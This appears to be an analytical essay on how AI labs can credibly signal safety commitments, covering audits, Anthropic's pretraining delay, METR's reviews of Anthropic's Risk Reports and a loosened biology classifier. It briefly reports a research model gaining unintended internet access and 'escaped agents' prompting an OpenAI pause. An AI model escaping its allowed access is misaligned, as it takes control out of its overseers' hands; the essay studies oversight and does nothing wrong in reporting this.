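One of CSET's case studies covers the release of language models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. CSET called the delay a costly signal of restraint and contrasted it with the launch of ChatGPT, which seemed to have pushed other companies to cut corners. CSET also credited OpenAI with a costly signal for publishing a system card with GPT-4.

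Anthropic may have lost a great deal by waiting, since ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot. But at the time, hardly anyone outside the company knew about the delay, so the public could learn nothing from it. A small company that wasn't ready to run a popular product might also have waited.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman had complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. He thought the criticism was dangerous while the FTC was investigating the company, and told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the report as academic work. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, he returned within days, and Toner left the board. The report was one of several grievances, but Altman evidently believed that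 how outsiders read a product launch could hurt OpenAI.

### An audit that only a careful lab would accept

Suppose a lab loosens a safeguard and wants people to believe that it did so responsibly. It offers to let an outsider audit the change and to pay a penalty of 20 if it fails. A careful lab would fail 10% of the time and a careless one 70%, so the expected penalties are

0.1 × 20 = 2 for the careful lab

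0.7 × 20 = 14 for the careless lab

If being believed is worth 10 to either lab, the careful lab gains 8 on average by accepting the audit and the careless lab loses 4, so only the careful lab accepts. The public can therefore believe a lab that accepts, even before the auditor starts work.

A harsher penalty isn't always more convincing. If the penalty is *P* and being believed is worth *V*, the audit separates the two labs only when

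0.1*P* < *V* < 0.7*P*

If *V* is 10, *P* has to be between about 14.3 and 100. The careless lab also accepts if *P* is lower, and even the careful lab refuses if *P* is higher, because it has a one-in-ten chance of failing by bad luck.

If both labs accept, the public learns nothing from the offer, but it still learns something from the result. If half of all labs are careful, a lab that passes has a 75% chance of being careful, and a lab that fails has a 12.5% chance.

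The value of being believed can also grow after the lab has agreed to the penalty. If *V* rises to 15, the careless lab accepts the same audit. Patell and Guest worry about a version of this they call the power shift problem, in which very capable AI might bring gains so large that sums that look enormous today would seem trivial. Their type shift problem is that the sender's aims may change, or other people may take over. A lab could be sincere in 2026 and have a different chief executive in 2028, so a yearly audit would be worth more than one large gesture.

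Rosenstock's test of fakeability is whether a lab could get the credit without doing the work. A careless lab might choose a lenient auditor or show it only the best evidence. If that cut the lab's chance of failing from 70% to 45%, its expected penalty would fall to 9, and it would accept the audit. An audit is therefore hard to fake only if careless labs fail it much more often than careful ones. Rosenstock also points out that an expensive signal may be incompatible with competitive success, in which case careful labs couldn't afford it.

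### The six-week delay

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. Amodei said that the company needed the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making AI more capable.

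In CSET's terms, the delay is mostly a sunk cost, and the 14-day wait is an instalment cost because it recurs with each new model. Announcing them ties Anthropic's hands a little, but the wait is easy to drop because Amodei called it "an experiment".

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on LessWrong. One reader asked how anyone could know that the pause wasn't safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside Anthropic would expose such a trick.

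Outsiders can't see the original schedule, so a delay is fairly easy to fake. But lying has become riskier for Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November, because shareholders can sue over false statements. An outside evaluator could also check the claim against a training plan dated before the decision, records of how the company used its computers in November and December, and the list of staff who changed jobs.

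It is harder to say how far the delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

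Both could be right, because a lab can release a product six weeks late without delaying the research that leads to dangerous abilities. But the low estimate weakens the signal somewhat, because if researchers spend the six weeks finding improvements for the next model, Anthropic gets back part of what it gave up.

The delay may not be the most important effect of the short waits. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept up 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid automation, they would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because a lab can continue its research with its previous model, which is only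 slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the amount hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new figures, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. He objects to the size of the slowdown, so his criticism would stand even if Anthropic proved that the whole announcement was true.

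Investors didn't treat the delay as a loss. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have caused the rise, or investors may have thought a more cautious company was less likely to have an accident or a fight with regulators. Still, if a delay raises a lab's share price, a careless lab has a reason to announce one too.

Recruitment raises the same difficulty. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, part of what he calls a "Race to the Top". If he is right, good conduct can spread without a law requiring it. But the recruiting advantage also raises *V* for labs that only want to look responsible, so a convincing signal has to be harder for them to send.

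The next test comes in January. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety, so the company would be judging its own work. An outside evaluator's report on what had improved since November would be better evidence than the delay itself.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety reasons from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

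OpenAI halted its most important work for 11 days, which was expensive, so the pause is good evidence that it took the problem seriously that week. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI will behave when nothing has gone wrong, because officials in several countries were already asking about its escaped agents, and a careless lab in that position might well have paused too.

The new rules should give outsiders more information, if anyone checks them. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Staff must write a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that a model is safe enough. Each model must also be reviewed before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

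An outside tester could check the last claim by giving the order without warning and timing the response. The reviews are easier to fake, because a committee that approves everything produces the same paperwork as a strict one. OpenAI could publish how often reviewers have held a model back or demanded changes. A few documented refusals would be quite convincing, though a count of zero would be hard to interpret.

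### What METR was free to publish

Anthropic has let METR review parts of its Risk Reports since early 2026. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that the February report's section on the risk from AI automating research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR released both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. Readers could therefore see what METR thought before and after Anthropic responded.

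METR also described the private evidence behind that updated review. The evidence included a copy of the report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Two reviews of August's Risk Report followed: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). METR worked under different terms each time.

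| | Review of 20 October | Review of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
| **Anthropic's power over the text** | It could redact any part or veto the whole review | It could redact information that wasn't public |
| **What METR disclosed** | Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes | All redactions that were important to the conclusions |
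| **Main finding** | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

A veto badly weakens an audit. In the worked example, a careless lab that could suppress a failed audit would face almost no expected penalty, so it would readily agree to be audited. The October review is more believable than its terms suggest, because it was critical and Anthropic did not block it. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also expected different terms for future reviews, now that Anthropic had promised evaluators more access.

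By November, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. That right mattered immediately, in an assessment published alongside the review. METR estimated there that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

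That reason is plausible, but a company would also give it if the evidence were embarrassing. Readers know that the conclusion rests partly on evidence they haven't seen. They can't check the estimate themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in its amended share filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's review may have encouraged the announcement, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

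### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is following its framework. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe, as far as secrecy allows, what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

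That is more than most labs had promised voluntarily, but it leaves out much of what a sceptic would want. A developer doesn't have to mark the changes, estimate their effects or ask an outsider to check them. It also decides, at least at first, whether a change is material. Thirty days is also long compared with a news cycle, and the public reaction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was largely over by then.

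The law may not even cover that policy. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. The duty to justify changes presumably applies to that framework, so Anthropic could rewrite the better-known policy without being legally required to justify the changes.

The fine is also small for a company that raised $81 billion in its share offering. A formal finding that a lab had misled the public would probably hurt it far more, by damaging its reputation.

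The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, calls for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. Signatories send it to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish it in full. The code has little to do with everyday safeguards. If a lab makes its chatbot refuse less, or retunes a classifier, it usually decides for itself what to tell people.

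### What a credible notice contains

A lab that wanted sceptics to believe it could include five things in its announcement.

1. **The old and new text, side by side.** Anyone can verify this, which makes it the hardest part to fake. Without it, reporters depend on the lab's summary.
2. **The reason, including any commercial one.** A lab can easily invent a reason, so this adds little alone. It becomes useful later, when people can compare it with what the lab does.
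3. **The expected effect on harmful requests and on harmless ones.** These should be two separate numbers, because a lab can improve one by making the other worse.
4. **Who checked, what they saw, and whether the lab could stop them publishing.** If the notice names the checkers, reporters can ask them.
5. **What would reverse the change.** A specific figure or event ties the lab's hands, because everyone can see when it should act.

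Anthropic already does some of this for its main policy. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section on changes to the policy since the last report, with a part on redactions. Anthropic announces changes to classifiers less formally, usually in a blog post.

### The biology post

Anthropic explained its loosening of Fable 5's biology safeguards in one such post on 7 August.

| A credible notice needs | What the post contains |
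|---|---|
| Old and new text | Examples of what it will now answer and what stays blocked, and a diagram of the moved boundary, but not the classifier's rules |
| The reason | A clear account of why the first version was so broad |
| Effect on harmless requests | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Effect on harmful requests | The classifier still "generally" triggers; no figure |
| Who checked | Unnamed experts inside and outside the company gave feedback on the rules |
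| What would reverse it | Nothing |

The best part of the announcement is the reason it gives for the change. Anthropic admits that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate people, because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It also explains why dangerous biology questions are hard to separate from legitimate ones. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen that it protects against.

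The most important missing figure is how many harmful requests the new classifier still blocks. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 biology requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 1,500. The company could truthfully report an 85% reduction in blocked requests whether those 1,500 include all 100 dangerous ones or only 50.

The post describes two changes that affect this figure differently. Anthropic moved the classifier's boundary, which by itself would let through more requests of every kind. It also made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would let through more harmless requests without increasing the number of dangerous ones it misses. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the change a loosening, and Anthropic called it an improvement. Both descriptions fit the post, and only a test on harmful requests could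 show which is more accurate.

Anthropic could probably have published such a figure safely, because an attacker can learn very little from a single percentage about which wording will work. Five weeks earlier, it had announced that its new cybersecurity classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

A fuller notice needn't be long. This one uses the post's facts and invented test results:

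> Fable 5 will now answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stay blocked. We attach the old and new rules, except for 12 lines that would help attackers. In our tests, the new classifier caused 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Out of 2,000 harmful requests, the old classifier caught 1,980 and the new one caught 1,970. An outside laboratory, named below, repeated the test and can publish its results without our approval. We will restore the old classifier if the new one catches fewer than 1,960 in any monthly test.

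### Secrets, auditors and headlines

Those 12 missing lines are a problem because, with a classifier, the lines that attackers would most like to read may also matter most to a sceptic. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. An outsider could read the missing lines in private and report whether the public version gives a fair picture. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provided for this, but only for a "highly capable" model, and only if the company judged that it had significantly redacted the report.

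The outsider may not be independent either. Evaluators need a lab's permission to see its models and data, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic has also announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm that makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude. It would be better if labs didn't choose their own auditors. Amodei proposes a law under which government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. Lifland, who disagrees with much of the essay, supports this proposal.

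Most people will never read the notice. In the invented version, the classifier's catch rate falls from 99% to 98.5%, which sounds minor, but the number of harmful requests it misses rises from 20 to 30. A reporter could accurately write that Fable 5 now misses 50% more of them. The lab can put these counts in the notice's first sentence and hope that reporters use them. A competitor that made the same change but published no figure for harmful requests would give reporters no number for such a headline.
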